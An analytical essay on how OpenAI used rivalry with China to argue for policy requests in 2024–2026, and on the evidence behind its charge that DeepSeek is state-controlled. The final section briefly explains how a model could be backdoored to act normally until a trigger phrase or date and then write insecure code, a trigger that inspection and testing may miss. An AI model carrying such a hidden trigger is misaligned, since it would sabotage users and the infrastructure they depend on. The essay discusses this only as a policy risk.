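GZERO Media suggested that Altman might have published the op-ed when he did because Kamala Harris's entry into the presidential race had made a Republican victory less certain, and he wanted to put concrete proposals in front of whoever won. Harris had entered only four days before the op-ed appeared, which left little time to plan it, although he could have revised an existing draft. Altman told Axios that OpenAI would work with either winner and that AI was much more a national issue than a party one. An argument about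 national rivalry suits that position because both parties already supported competing with China.

### Blocked access and work for the military

In June 2024, shortly before the op-ed, OpenAI told developers in China that from 9 July it would block their access to its API, which lets other software use OpenAI's models. China had never been on the company's list of supported countries, so OpenAI was enforcing an existing rule more strictly.

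In May Altman had named access as one of the questions OpenAI had not settled. The block on developers in China did not settle it either, but it excluded people "who happen to live in a certain country", which he had said he did not want to do. The open access he promised in his democratic future did not extend to them. Security may also have been a reason for the block. Valerie Wirtschafter, who interviewed him at Brookings, mentioned that OpenAI had recently acted against five state-linked groups that were using ChatGPT for tasks such as coding and translation.

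OpenAI was also looking for customers in the American government. On 17 October 2024, *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (Lazzaro, 2024) reported that the company increasingly wanted to sell to the armed forces. A week later the White House released a national security memorandum on AI that encouraged agencies to adopt the technology to keep an edge over foreign adversaries. The Hill's *OpenAI outlines national security approach* describes the memorandum as the first of its kind.

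In a statement published the same day, OpenAI (2024) welcomed the memorandum and agreed with its emphasis on chips, electricity and data centres, the same infrastructure Altman had asked for in July. It wrote that democracies should continue to lead in AI, guided by "freedom, fairness, and respect for human rights", and that AI could help them protect people and deter adversaries. It did not name any rival state or company.

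The statement also listed work OpenAI was already doing for the government: helping DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, with cyber defence, and a research partnership with Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. OpenAI's rules still prohibited using its technology to harm people or develop weapons, and its policy and national security teams would review each proposed use. In July Altman had used the contest between democracies and authoritarian states to argue for government help for AI companies, and by October OpenAI was using it to explain what it could sell to the government.

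## The 2025 submissions and how they tied each request to China

On 13 January 2025 OpenAI published *AI in America* (2025), which it calls its Economic Blueprint. The Blueprint turned the argument of Altman's op-ed into a list of requests to the American government. GZERO Media (2025) pointed out that it came out in the last week of the Biden administration, so OpenAI was writing mainly for the incoming Trump administration. When Lehane wrote to OSTP in March, he took most of his requests from the Blueprint.

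### The Economic Blueprint

The Blueprint called AI "a race America can and must win" and named chips, data, energy and talent as the keys to winning. It asked for faster permits, more power lines, federal purchase commitments to encourage private investment, and national rules in place of state ones. Lehane told Fox News that the American lead was "not guaranteed" and that many of the policies were meant to preserve it.

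OpenAI mentioned China most directly when discussing investment. It wrote that an estimated $175 billion in global funds was waiting to be invested in AI projects, and that if the United States did not attract the money, it would go to projects backed by China. OpenAI did not say who had made the estimate, or why investors who passed over America would choose China rather than Europe, Japan or the Gulf. Eight days later OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend almost three times as much on American data centres, which suggests that investors were already willing to fund American projects.

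The Blueprint's case against heavy regulation hardly depended on China, because it was about losing an industry and would apply equally if a friendly country gained it. OpenAI's main example was Victorian Britain, where the Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to walk in front of every car with a flag and limited cars to four miles an hour. The United States removed obstacles to cars instead, and became the centre of the industry.

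### Three principles and four Chinese advantages

Lehane's submission of 13 March 2025 repeats the Blueprint's three principles of democratic AI:

1. "A free market promoting free and fair competition that drives innovation."
2. Freedom for developers and users to direct OpenAI's tools "as they see fit". In exchange they follow "clear, common-sense technical standards" that help keep AI safe, and are accountable when they don't.
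3. Preventing governments from using AI to "amass power and control their citizens", or to threaten or coerce other countries.

The word "technical" is new. In January the principle referred only to "standards", which could include rules about who may use a model and for what.

None of the principles mentions elections or courts. The first two are about markets and OpenAI's customers, and they limit a company's power only through competition. The third is stricter than OpenAI probably intended, because armed forces exist partly to threaten other states, and in the same document Lehane offered to develop custom models for American national security agencies.

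He then listed four "strategic advantages" that China had. As an authoritarian state, it could marshal resources quickly. Through its Belt and Road programme of infrastructure abroad, it could press other countries to adopt Chinese AI. It also benefited from "regulatory arbitrage" created by American state laws, and from "copyright arbitrage" created by democracies that did not clearly protect AI training. (Arbitrage here means profiting from the difference between two sets of rules.)

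The last two advantages are American and European laws that OpenAI wanted to change or prevent. By counting them as Chinese advantages, Lehane made changing or preventing them a matter of national security. He similarly wrote that people's "freedom of intelligence" needed protection both from autocratic powers and from "layers of laws and bureaucracy", which would include state AI bills.

### The five requests

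The last column of this table is an inference from OpenAI's business. Lehane did not discuss what the company would gain.

| Request | What OpenAI asked for | How China came in | What OpenAI stood to gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Relief from state rules on the security of frontier models, for companies that voluntarily work with the federal government | States can enforce their laws more easily against American companies than Chinese ones | One voluntary federal scheme in place of many binding state laws |
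| Export controls | Looser limits for most countries, strict ones for China | The PRC will coerce countries that need AI tools and funds into using its systems | More foreign customers and more places to build |
| Copyright | Government support for treating AI training as fair use | Chinese developers will use copyrighted works anyway | Training data without licence fees, and support in lawsuits |
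| Infrastructure | Purchase commitments, guarantees, tax credits, loans, faster permits, power lines | Investment will otherwise go to projects that the CCP backs | Cheaper capital and quicker power for projects such as Stargate |
| Government adoption | Faster security approvals, purchasing and clearances, and money for custom models | The PRC has ambitious targets for AI in its administration and military | A very large customer |

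The requests in the last two rows depend least on the argument about China. Lehane's best evidence on government adoption was domestic. Federal security approval took 12 to 18 months, while the commercial equivalent took one to three. That delay would be worth fixing whatever Beijing's targets were. His proposed criteria for a faster route included being incorporated in the United States and having one's own model in the top 20 on a recognised test. These would exclude Chinese companies, but also most small American ones.

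In the infrastructure request, the $175 billion had become "hundreds of billions", with the same two possible destinations. Federal guarantees and purchase commitments would lower the cost of building data centres by making taxpayers liable for part of the loss if demand for AI fell short. By June, OpenAI (2025) was describing Stargate as a "strategic capability" that would protect the security of America and its allies.

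### Three tiers and two markets

In January 2025 the Biden administration published its AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers and limited how many advanced chips most of them could buy. Lehane wanted to keep the tiers but move far more countries into the top one.

- Tier I would contain American allies, and other countries that committed to democratic AI principles and posed little risk of passing chips on. They would face no national cap on computing power.
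- Tier II would contain only countries that had failed to stop controlled chips or other American technology from reaching Tier III. They would face stricter security requirements and have a route to promotion.
- Tier III would contain China and a few countries aligned with it, and would have no access to democratic AI systems.

The scheme has no tier for a country that has a clean record on chip export controls but does not want to commit to the principles. American allies, however, seem to qualify for Tier I simply because they are allies, which helps partner governments that are not democracies.

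To explain the purpose of the tiers, Lehane borrowed two terms from business plans. The "total addressable market" is everyone who might buy a product, which he defined as the whole world minus the PRC and its few allies. The "serviceable addressable market" is the part a seller can realistically reach, which he defined as the countries that would prefer to build AI on "democratic rails". He gave no figures, but suppose China and its allies spend $20 of every $100 the world spends on AI. The total market is then $80. If $50 of that comes from countries that prefer democratic AI, that $50 is the serviceable market, and the other $30 comes from countries that are undecided or don't care. The government's job would be to secure commitments for as much of that $50 as possible.

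Counted this way, every foreign sale by an American AI company is a gain for democracy. This view has some merit. A country that builds its systems on Huawei chips may find it expensive to switch later, so tight limits on American exports could send customers to Chinese suppliers for a long time. But looser limits also make it easier to smuggle chips to China. Which effect is larger depends on how many customers American companies would lose under the caps and how many chips would be smuggled without them, and Lehane estimated neither.

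Although he wanted some rules loosened, he suggested extending the controls on China to the chips needed to run models on a large scale. He also wanted security rules that would keep Chinese equipment and some Chinese models out of Tier I data centres.

### The copyright argument, step by step

Fair use is the American doctrine that allows people to use copyrighted works without permission in some circumstances. Whether it covers AI training was a live question in March 2025, when newspapers and authors were suing OpenAI. Lehane wrote that applying it to AI was "a matter of national security". His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

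1. The Chinese state supports its key industries, so Chinese AI developers will have unrestricted access to copyrighted data.
2. That data will improve their models.
3. Without fair use, American companies will not have the same access.
4. In that case "the race for AI is effectively over" and China wins.
5. A Chinese victory would be a defeat for democratic AI.
6. So the United States should ensure that American companies can train on copyrighted works as fair use.

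The first step is probably true, but his argument for it is poor. State support for industry is evidence about subsidies and shows little about whether authors can enforce their rights. Elsewhere in the submission he gave a better reason, that China is unlikely to respect other countries' intellectual property and probably already has the same data.

The second step is reasonable too. How much the extra data helps is what matters, and that comes up again at step 4.

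Contrary to step 3, American labs could still get training data if courts decided that training is not fair use. They could buy licences, use works that are out of copyright, or train on government data, which Lehane also requested. The News/Media Alliance, which represents more than 2,000 media organisations, proposed licensing agreements in its comments to OSTP, according to Just Security. Licences would take money and time, possibly a great deal of both, and Google complained to OSTP that negotiations with data holders are often lengthy and unpredictable. These burdens are a good reason to worry about small companies in particular.

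The fourth step is the least plausible, and one of OpenAI's own principles counts against it. Lehane wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it:

intelligence ≈ log(resources)

With logarithms to base 10, ten times the resources adds one unit of intelligence, and halving them subtracts log 2, or about 0.3 of a unit, whatever the lab's size. So if copyright rules halved a lab's effective resources, it would lose about a third of what it gains from a tenfold expansion. That is a real handicap, but labs expand tenfold fairly often. The calculation treats data as interchangeable with computing power, but if good data ran out, more chips might not make up for it. Lehane also believed the value of each extra unit grows extremely fast, which would make small gaps matter more. Even so, he gave much too little support for the claim "effectively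 over."

Data is also only one of the four inputs OpenAI had listed in January, and the United States was restricting China's access to another, chips. Even if Chinese developers already had all the data they wanted, it had not yet put them ahead. Lehane himself described R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, as at best on a par with several American models.

Even if all of this is wrong and the first five steps hold, they show only that American labs must be able to train on copyrighted works, not that they should be able to do it for free. Competition with China has no bearing on who should pay, because Congress could let labs train on anything they like and make them pay authors at a fixed rate. As long as the rate was affordable, this would meet the national security concern just as well as fair use would.

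Lehane partly anticipated this objection. He wrote that restricting American labs would do little to protect creators, since China would use their work regardless. But creators are still better off being paid only by American labs than not being paid at all.

The same argument would also apply to American privacy law, which Chinese companies may ignore as well, yet nobody concludes that American companies should be free to ignore it. In the same submission, Lehane criticised DeepSeek over its users' privacy and accused the CCP of treating violations of American intellectual property as "a feature, not a flaw". That accusation is consistent with his argument if training is fair use, since American labs would then not be violating intellectual property, but whether training is fair use is the point in dispute.

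OpenAI has a better argument for fair use that does not mention China. Lehane wrote that its models learn patterns from works rather than reproducing them, and do not erode the works' commercial value. Rights holders dispute this, but a court can at least examine the claim. *Copyright and the AI Action Plan* (Sag, 2025) also recommended that the government affirm broad copyright exceptions for AI training to keep America's lead. Sag, a copyright scholar, based the recommendation on a comparison of how countries treat training, and described an international equilibrium, if not yet a consensus.

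OpenAI had made a milder argument in the Blueprint in January. It wrote that developers in other countries ignored intellectual property owners, and that without "sensible measures" the same content would train AI elsewhere "for the benefit of other economies". In March it named the PRC and warned of losing the race rather than some economic benefit. R1 had come out between the two documents. Lehane acknowledged that copyright was the only area where he was updating the Blueprint.

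His requests were modest by comparison. He wanted the government to resist foreign copyright rules, assess how much data American companies could get, release more of its own data, and weigh in on lawsuits where "pro-innovation principles" were at risk. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* reports that Meta went further and asked Trump to declare by executive order that training is fair use.

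### State laws before and after the turn to China

OpenAI had opposed state regulation before it made China its main reason for doing so. On 21 August 2024, less than a month after Altman's op-ed, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the California state senator Scott Wiener about SB 1047, Wiener's bill on critical harms from frontier models, such as help with biological or nuclear weapons. The bill provided for safety and security protocols and for enforcement by state bodies, including the attorney general.

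In the letter, OpenAI (2024) argued for leaving such matters to the federal government, mainly because federal agencies had the expertise on weapons and national security and because a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. OpenAI mentioned China once, in a sentence about keeping a competitive advantage "against countries like China". Kwon also cited the op-ed, but for its suggestion that America share AI with allies and developing countries.

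Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", as quoted in Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This is nearly right, since Kwon objected to state agencies enforcing the rules but named no safety requirement that companies should not have to meet. He also praised the Biden administration's executive order on AI and its new AI Safety Institute, so his position was that the federal government should regulate frontier models and had begun to do so.

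Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, but Lehane still used it in March 2025 as his example of the state rules that companies needed protection from. By then Trump had revoked Biden's order, and Lehane proposed a federal partnership that would be "purely voluntary". Participating companies would share information and test their models with the government, and in return states could not regulate them on frontier model security. OpenAI had previously preferred federal rules to state ones, but it was now asking for relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation.

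Lehane also cited 781 AI bills that state legislators had introduced that year. The number is a poor measure of the burden on OpenAI, because most bills never become law and his request covered only those about frontier model security. He conceded in a footnote that only Congress can override state laws, so OSTP could not have granted the request.

In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, Lehane (2025) argued that companies in "the communist-led People's Republic of China" were unlikely to obey state laws and would benefit from rules that burdened their American competitors. He asked Newsom to imagine how hard the Space Race would have been if regulations had encumbered California's aerospace industry. A year earlier, Kwon had devoted half a sentence to China in a letter on much the same subject.

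Lehane's request to Newsom makes the argument look weaker. He proposed that California treat a company as compliant if it signed the European Union's code of practice for AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code, which he said already created requirements similar to many that California was considering. In March he had complained that some state laws copied the EU. If OpenAI could accept such requirements from the EU, they were presumably not heavy enough to make the United States lose a race with China. His objection to duplicate and inconsistent rules is more convincing, but it doesn't depend on competition with China.

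The law professor Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that this kind of reasoning depends on three assumptions: that a lead gained through deregulation will last, that regulation slows companies down a lot, and that the extra speed is worth more to national security than the safeguards given up. Abiri disputes the first by pointing out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. But a shrinking lead can be used to argue for speed. Lehane also thought the lead was narrow and shrinking, and concluded that America could not risk any delay. The second assumption is easier to challenge, and OpenAI's willingness to sign the European code is evidence against it.

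### How Google and Anthropic used China

Google asked OSTP for much the same things as OpenAI on the same day, but largely without citing China. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google requested federal law to override state rules on frontier models, copyright exceptions for training, more electricity, export controls that did not disadvantage American cloud companies, and easier government purchasing. It wrote of a "global AI competition" but named China only in a passage on patents, where it worried that foreign companies could use wrongly granted patents to block American ones.

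Anthropic's submission, filed a week earlier, was as hawkish as OpenAI's but had a different purpose. Anthropic (2025) wanted to stop sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the existing controls, and to lower the limit on what middle-tier countries could order without review, then 1,700 Nvidia H100s, or about $40 million. It also called for government testing of powerful models and much better security at frontier labs. It mentioned DeepSeek because R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic made no requests about copyright or overriding state laws.

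Anthropic cited competition with China mainly to argue for more restrictions, some of which would apply to Anthropic, while OpenAI cited it mainly to argue for fewer. Anthropic had interests at stake too. It sells to the government, needs electricity, and competes with Chinese labs for customers, while chipmakers would bear most of the cost of tighter chip controls. But little about policy follows from the rivalry alone, since both labs agreed that America must stay ahead of China and still disagreed about whether American export rules were too tight or too loose.

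### The "electron gap"

On 27 October 2025 Lehane wrote to Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP, about electricity. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of power capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. (One gigawatt is roughly enough for a small city.) He called the difference an "electron gap" and asked for a national target of 100 gigawatts of new capacity a year.

The main figures are consistent with those in OpenAI's *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), from the month before. Total American capacity was 1,251 gigawatts, so China did add the equivalent of more than a third of the US grid in one year. Lehane wrote that China accounted for more than half of global electricity growth and that the United States "contributed just 51 GW, or 12%", but that percentage is misleading. If 51 gigawatts were 12 percent of the world's new capacity, the world would have added 425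 gigawatts, less than China added alone. The 12 percent must refer to something else, perhaps growth in electricity generated, or American additions as a share of Chinese ones.

There are also reasons to discount the headline comparison. Capacity is the most a power plant can produce, and much of what China built in 2024 was solar and wind, which produce well below their maximum most of the time. China also has about four times as many people as the United States, so the gap of roughly eight to one falls to about two to one per person. Most of China's new electricity goes to homes, factories and vehicles, which need far more than AI does. The whole Stargate plan was for 10 gigawatts, under one percent of American capacity, and Anthropic had asked for 50 gigawatts for the American AI industry by 2027.

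Lehane did not show how he arrived at 100 gigawatts a year. That target would roughly double the American rate of construction, but China at its 2024 pace would still add more than four times as much, so the gap he described would remain. He wrote that the new capacity would meet ordinary demand and replace retiring plants as well as power AI, and a reader could check the target by adding up those needs, without any Chinese figures.

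The better evidence in the letter is about delay. One transmission line in the Midwest took 13 years to complete, and lead times for critical grid equipment often exceeded two years. If OpenAI has the chips for a data centre but must wait years for power, it has a serious problem that a Chinese lab may not have, because China builds faster. But Chinese labs have trouble getting advanced chips, so a large surplus of electricity does not by itself give China the lead.

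The requests are a mixed group, and the comparison with China supports some much better than others:

- A strategic reserve of copper, aluminium, rare earths and semiconductor materials has a good connection to China, because a rival that dominates supply can cut it off. The gap in power capacity, though, is not the reason.
- Faster permits and new power lines follow from the delays, and would be useful without a rival.
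- An existing tax credit for chip factories would extend to AI servers and data centres. This would reduce costs for Stargate directly, and nothing about Chinese power stations shows that data centres need a subsidy.
- A "Classified Stargate" would combine private and government money to build secure data centres for defence and intelligence work, outside the constraints of the largest cloud companies. It would answer a shortage of chips in classified systems, and it would help OpenAI sell to agencies that now depend on those companies.

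Lehane also renewed the request for protection from state laws, again for companies that partnered with the federal government. To support the economic case, he cited an internal OpenAI estimate that the first $1 trillion of AI infrastructure, a good share of which OpenAI planned to build, could add more than 5 percent to growth over three years.

### What the government adopted

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The full text, in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), includes several of OpenAI's March requests in some form. The administration planned to exempt many data centre projects from lengthy environmental review, open federal land to them and expand the grid. It wanted every federal employee who could benefit from a frontier language model to have access to one. It also planned to evaluate Chinese models for backdoors and to support open-weight models.

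Some of what OpenAI had requested came through other channels. In June the commerce secretary had turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and made it the industry's main point of contact for testing, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). This role was close to the "front door" Lehane had proposed. An executive order issued the same day as the plan offered financial support to large data centre projects. By October Lehane was congratulating the administration on faster security approvals for government software.

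Google and Anthropic had also asked OSTP for faster permits, so OpenAI should not get credit for all of this. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* says that many of the plan's recommendations reflect Anthropic's own submission.

On exports, the administration adopted OpenAI's aim but not the tiered system. The Commerce Department had announced in May that it would rescind the diffusion rule, which contained the tiers. The plan instead provides for packages of American chips, models and software for "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". A country has to meet American security requirements, but it does not have to commit to democratic principles, the condition Lehane had proposed for countries that were not already allies.

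The plan contains nothing on copyright. In March 2026 the White House proposed a framework to Congress that would avoid mandatory licences for training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026). That would suit OpenAI, but it is weaker than declaring that training is fair use.

The request on state laws proved the hardest to win. On 1 July 2025 the Senate left a five-year ban on state AI regulation out of Trump's tax bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). Three weeks later the Action Plan offered a weaker measure, letting agencies limit AI funding for states whose rules they considered burdensome. International Center for Law & Economics' *tldr White House AI Action Plan* (2025) calls this "Federal Preemption by Other Means". In December Republicans also kept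 a ban out of the annual defence bill, according to Belanger's *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* (2025). Trump then issued an executive order calling for a national framework.

The funding threat had some effect. MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* reports that Tennessee legislators gutted a bill on frontier models after the White House intervened, and that a liability bill in Missouri met resistance because the state could have lost $900 million in federal broadband money. But only Congress could give OpenAI the legal protection it had asked for, and Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) argued that this would take support from both parties. Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that a draft bill released in June 2026 by a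 Republican and a Democrat in the House would override state AI laws for three years.

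## The charge that DeepSeek is state-controlled

In his March 2025 submission, Lehane singled out the Chinese company DeepSeek, calling it "simultaneously state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". Less than two months earlier, DeepSeek had released a model that alarmed American investors and officials. In three sentences, Lehane made at least five claims, and the evidence for them varies greatly in strength. He claimed that the Chinese state funds DeepSeek, that it controls DeepSeek, that Chinese law obliges the company to hand over user data, that the CCP could make it manipulate its models, and that the models are more likely than others to help with crime.

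### DeepSeek and the release of R1

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund billionaire, founded DeepSeek in 2023. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, describe Liang's fund, High-Flyer, as its owner. Exovera (2025) reproduced company records that instead show a partnership holding 99 percent of the shares and Liang holding 1 percent directly. Liang has a majority stake in the partnership, according to CyberScoop's *House investigation into DeepSeek teases out funding, security realities*, so he controlled the company either way. High-Flyer invested at least $420 million and gave DeepSeek access to its supercomputer, which had 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips.

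DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's second inauguration, and published the model's weights. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its results were similar to those of OpenAI's reasoning model, o1, at a much lower price. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT by 27 January. Shares in companies with large investments in AI also fell.

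Much of the alarm came from the claim that R1 had cost only $6 million. CyberScoop points out that this figure covered a final training run and left out the much larger costs leading up to it. The analytics company SemiAnalysis thought DeepSeek probably had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips. So R1 was good evidence that a Chinese lab could get close to the American frontier despite export controls, but not that anyone could do it for $6 million.

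### From "new competitor" to state-controlled

On the night of 27 January, Altman responded to R1 on X as he might have to a model from Google or another commercial rival. He called it "an impressive model", particularly for its price, and said it was "legit invigorating to have a new competitor". In the same post, quoted in The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*, he promised much better models and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward.

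Within two days, David Sacks, Trump's new adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, told Fox News that OpenAI had evidence that DeepSeek had trained its model on the outputs of OpenAI's model, a practice called distillation. Nolan (2025) reported the interview on 29 January in *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’*.

Altman had treated R1 as a commercial competitor, but by 13 March Lehane was presenting it as part of a contest between states. He played down its capabilities and treated it as "a gauge of the state of this competition", meaning America's competition with the CCP. Altman had been writing for the public, including customers and investors, while Lehane was writing for the White House. The two statements do not contradict each other, because a state-controlled company can also be an invigorating competitor, but Altman had not hinted at any danger to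 national security.

Lehane offered very little evidence for the charges. The page where he makes them links to only two documents. One is OpenAI's Economic Blueprint, which he cited for the principles of democratic AI. The other is a blog post by Cisco, a maker of network equipment, on security risks in DeepSeek and other reasoning models. He linked to nothing on state subsidies, state control or Chinese law.

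The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, replied the next day that OpenAI was presenting protectionism as a defense of democracy. It called this an "increasingly tiresome trope" that others had already used against Huawei and TikTok. OpenAI had an obvious interest in restricting a competitor that gave its models away, but its accusations could still be true, so each one needs checking.

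### Government money

In March 2025 there was little public evidence that the state subsidized DeepSeek. The strongest evidence came a month later from the House Select Committee on the CCP, whose investigation found that DeepSeek belonged to an "innovation corridor" in Hangzhou, a state-sponsored development zone. Companies in such a zone may well get grants or cheap premises, but membership does not show that DeepSeek received any particular sum, and the traceable money came from High-Flyer.

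The state did invest in DeepSeek in 2026. DeepSeek had refused outside investors for years, and when it decided to accept them, Fortune (2026) reported that a government fund for the chip industry was leading the round. But TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) reports that in the final round, Liang himself contributed 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion RMB, the internet company Tencent 10 billion, and the state's National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund 1 billion, or about 2 percent.

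The state's part in the second round, that autumn, was much larger. State investors provided about 27 percent of the 105.5 billion RMB raised, which brought their share of the two rounds combined to about 19 percent, according to figures from The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* cited in Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026). The state investors included China Mobile and China Telecom, two state-owned phone companies that also appear in the registration records described in Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026).

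"State-subsidized" is therefore closer to the truth now than when Lehane wrote it. Even so, most people would call this an investment, since these investors bought shares that private investors also wanted and presumably hope to make a profit. If any government support counts as a subsidy, Lehane was asking for one too, since the same submission requested tax credits, loans and guarantees for American AI infrastructure.

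### Who directs the company

China's leaders took an interest in DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek, Unitree, and the Six Dragons* reports that Premier Li Qiang met Liang in January 2025. According to The Decoder, Liang received invitations to meet the leadership after R1, and local governments started using DeepSeek's models. This is evidence of official favour, but American AI executives also meet their country's leaders, and such meetings don't show that a government runs a company.

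The limits on staff are more serious. In March 2025, reports appeared that High-Flyer was holding the passports of key DeepSeek employees, especially researchers, so that they could not leave China without approval. It was unclear whether the company or the government had ordered this. The practice later spread to other private AI companies, which makes a purely internal decision less likely, although an employer might do it to protect trade secrets or keep rivals from poaching its staff. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes the line between company policy and government guidance as blurred in practice.

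NDTV also relayed a claim that the Chinese government now had a direct role in deciding who could invest in DeepSeek. If true, this is probably the best evidence for Lehane's wording, because a government that chooses a company's owners has considerable power over it. But choosing the owners is different from deciding what the company builds. The US government also blocks some foreign investments in American companies without running those companies.

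The House Select Committee on the CCP published its report on 16 April 2025, a month after OpenAI's submission. Under the heading "Foreign Control", *Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi Unveil Explosive Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025) stated that a "CCP-linked company" owned and operated DeepSeek and that it was "ideologically aligned with Xi Jinping Thought". The ideological link seems to come from the innovation corridor, a government initiative that takes Xi's thought as its guide. However, the report also found that Liang, a billionaire, controlled DeepSeek, and it described DeepSeek and High-Flyer as "an integrated ecosystem under Liang's control".

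Later events mostly support that finding. The terms of DeepSeek's first funding round kept Liang in charge (Jiang, 2026, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*). According to Eastmoney, investors had to put their money into an entity that Liang held, give up their votes and keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek went public earlier. Only the national AI fund was exempt. That exemption may suggest state influence, but the fund's 1 billion RMB bought only about 0.3 percent of a company worth over $50 billion, which is too little to outvote Liang.

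In July 2026 DeepSeek told some would-be investors that it was suspending the second round. According to Fan and Li, this was partly because Liang was frustrated that remarks attributed to him had spread online, including some about China's reliance on Nvidia chips and its persistent lag behind the United States. A founder who can suspend a deal of that size over a leak has considerable freedom, although officials may also have disliked the remarks.

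DeepSeek's aims also differ from Beijing's. Liang has told investors that he is pursuing AGI and puts research ahead of short-term profit. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, testified to the House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want to use AI in factories, hospitals and government services, and that AGI is not their goal (Chan 2026). If the state were setting DeepSeek's research agenda, the company would probably talk more about these uses.

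Lehane's own text gives another reason to doubt the charge. In the sentence before the phrase "state-controlled", he warned that the CCP could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models. That describes a company that makes its own decisions, which the state might override. The warning is reasonable, since Beijing could probably force DeepSeek to obey on a matter it cared about. But it could do the same to any company in China, and if that is enough to make a company "state-controlled", the term does not distinguish DeepSeek from the others. In March 2025, TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* found no direct evidence of government control. Evidence since then shows growing state influence over the company, though Liang still runs it.

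### User data and where the model runs

The claim about user data is the best supported of the five. Chinese national security law requires companies to hand over user data when the government asks. DeepSeek's app collects chat histories, device details and typing rhythm, and sends them through the infrastructure of China Mobile, which the US government has designated a Chinese military company. The app also leaves much of this traffic unencrypted, so criminals could intercept it.

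The legal duty does not show that the Chinese government has actually obtained Americans' data from DeepSeek. The House committee announced that DeepSeek "covertly funnels American user data to the Chinese Communist Party", but conceded in its report that "the extent of data transmission remains unconfirmed", as quoted by CyberScoop. Lehane also went beyond the legal duty when he wrote that DeepSeek uses the data to train more capable systems "for the CCP's use". It would be normal for an AI company to train on its users' conversations, but he gave no evidence that DeepSeek did so on the party's behalf.

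This risk depends on where the model runs. DeepSeek's app sends users' questions to DeepSeek, but people who download the weights and run them on a home computer don't send their questions anywhere, because the weights are a file of numbers and cannot transmit data by themselves. Companies can also rent R1 from an American cloud provider. Asianet Newsable's *China's AI 'National Treasure' DeepSeek restricts engineers' travel over data leak fears* mentions that Amazon and Microsoft offered it.

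| Where the model runs | Who receives the user's questions | What risk remains |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app or website | DeepSeek, and through it possibly the Chinese government | Data collection, slanted or unsafe answers, and changes to the model without notice |
| An American cloud service | The cloud provider | Slanted or unsafe answers |
| The user's own computer | Nobody else | Slanted or unsafe answers |

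Lehane blurred this distinction when he gave "freely available" as one reason DeepSeek's users lose their privacy. A free app can attract people who then give up their data, but free weights let people use the model without giving DeepSeek any. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) did this when it tested a later model, DeepSeek V4, by running the weights on cloud chips it chose, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to look closely at how people actually deploy Chinese open-weight models before acting on them.

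### Manipulation and harmful answers

Some manipulation of DeepSeek's models is obvious. R1's chatbot would not discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The House committee found that DeepSeek altered more than 85 percent of responses to suppress content about democracy, Taiwan, Hong Kong and human rights, which presumably means responses to questions on those subjects. CAISI published its first evaluation on 30 September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading CCP narratives as the American models did. A developer can train such behavior into a model's weights, so downloading the model does not remove it.

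Lehane was worried about sabotage of power grids and other critical infrastructure, which would be worse than censorship. Such sabotage is technically possible, because a developer could train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase or date comes up, and then to write code with a security hole. Nobody can reliably find such a trigger by inspecting the weights, and a test will miss it unless the testers happen to set it off. But CAISI's main findings include no deliberate sabotage, and publishing the weights limits what the CCP could do later. If Beijing ordered a change, DeepSeek could make it in its app overnight, but copies of the model that people had already downloaded would stay as they were.

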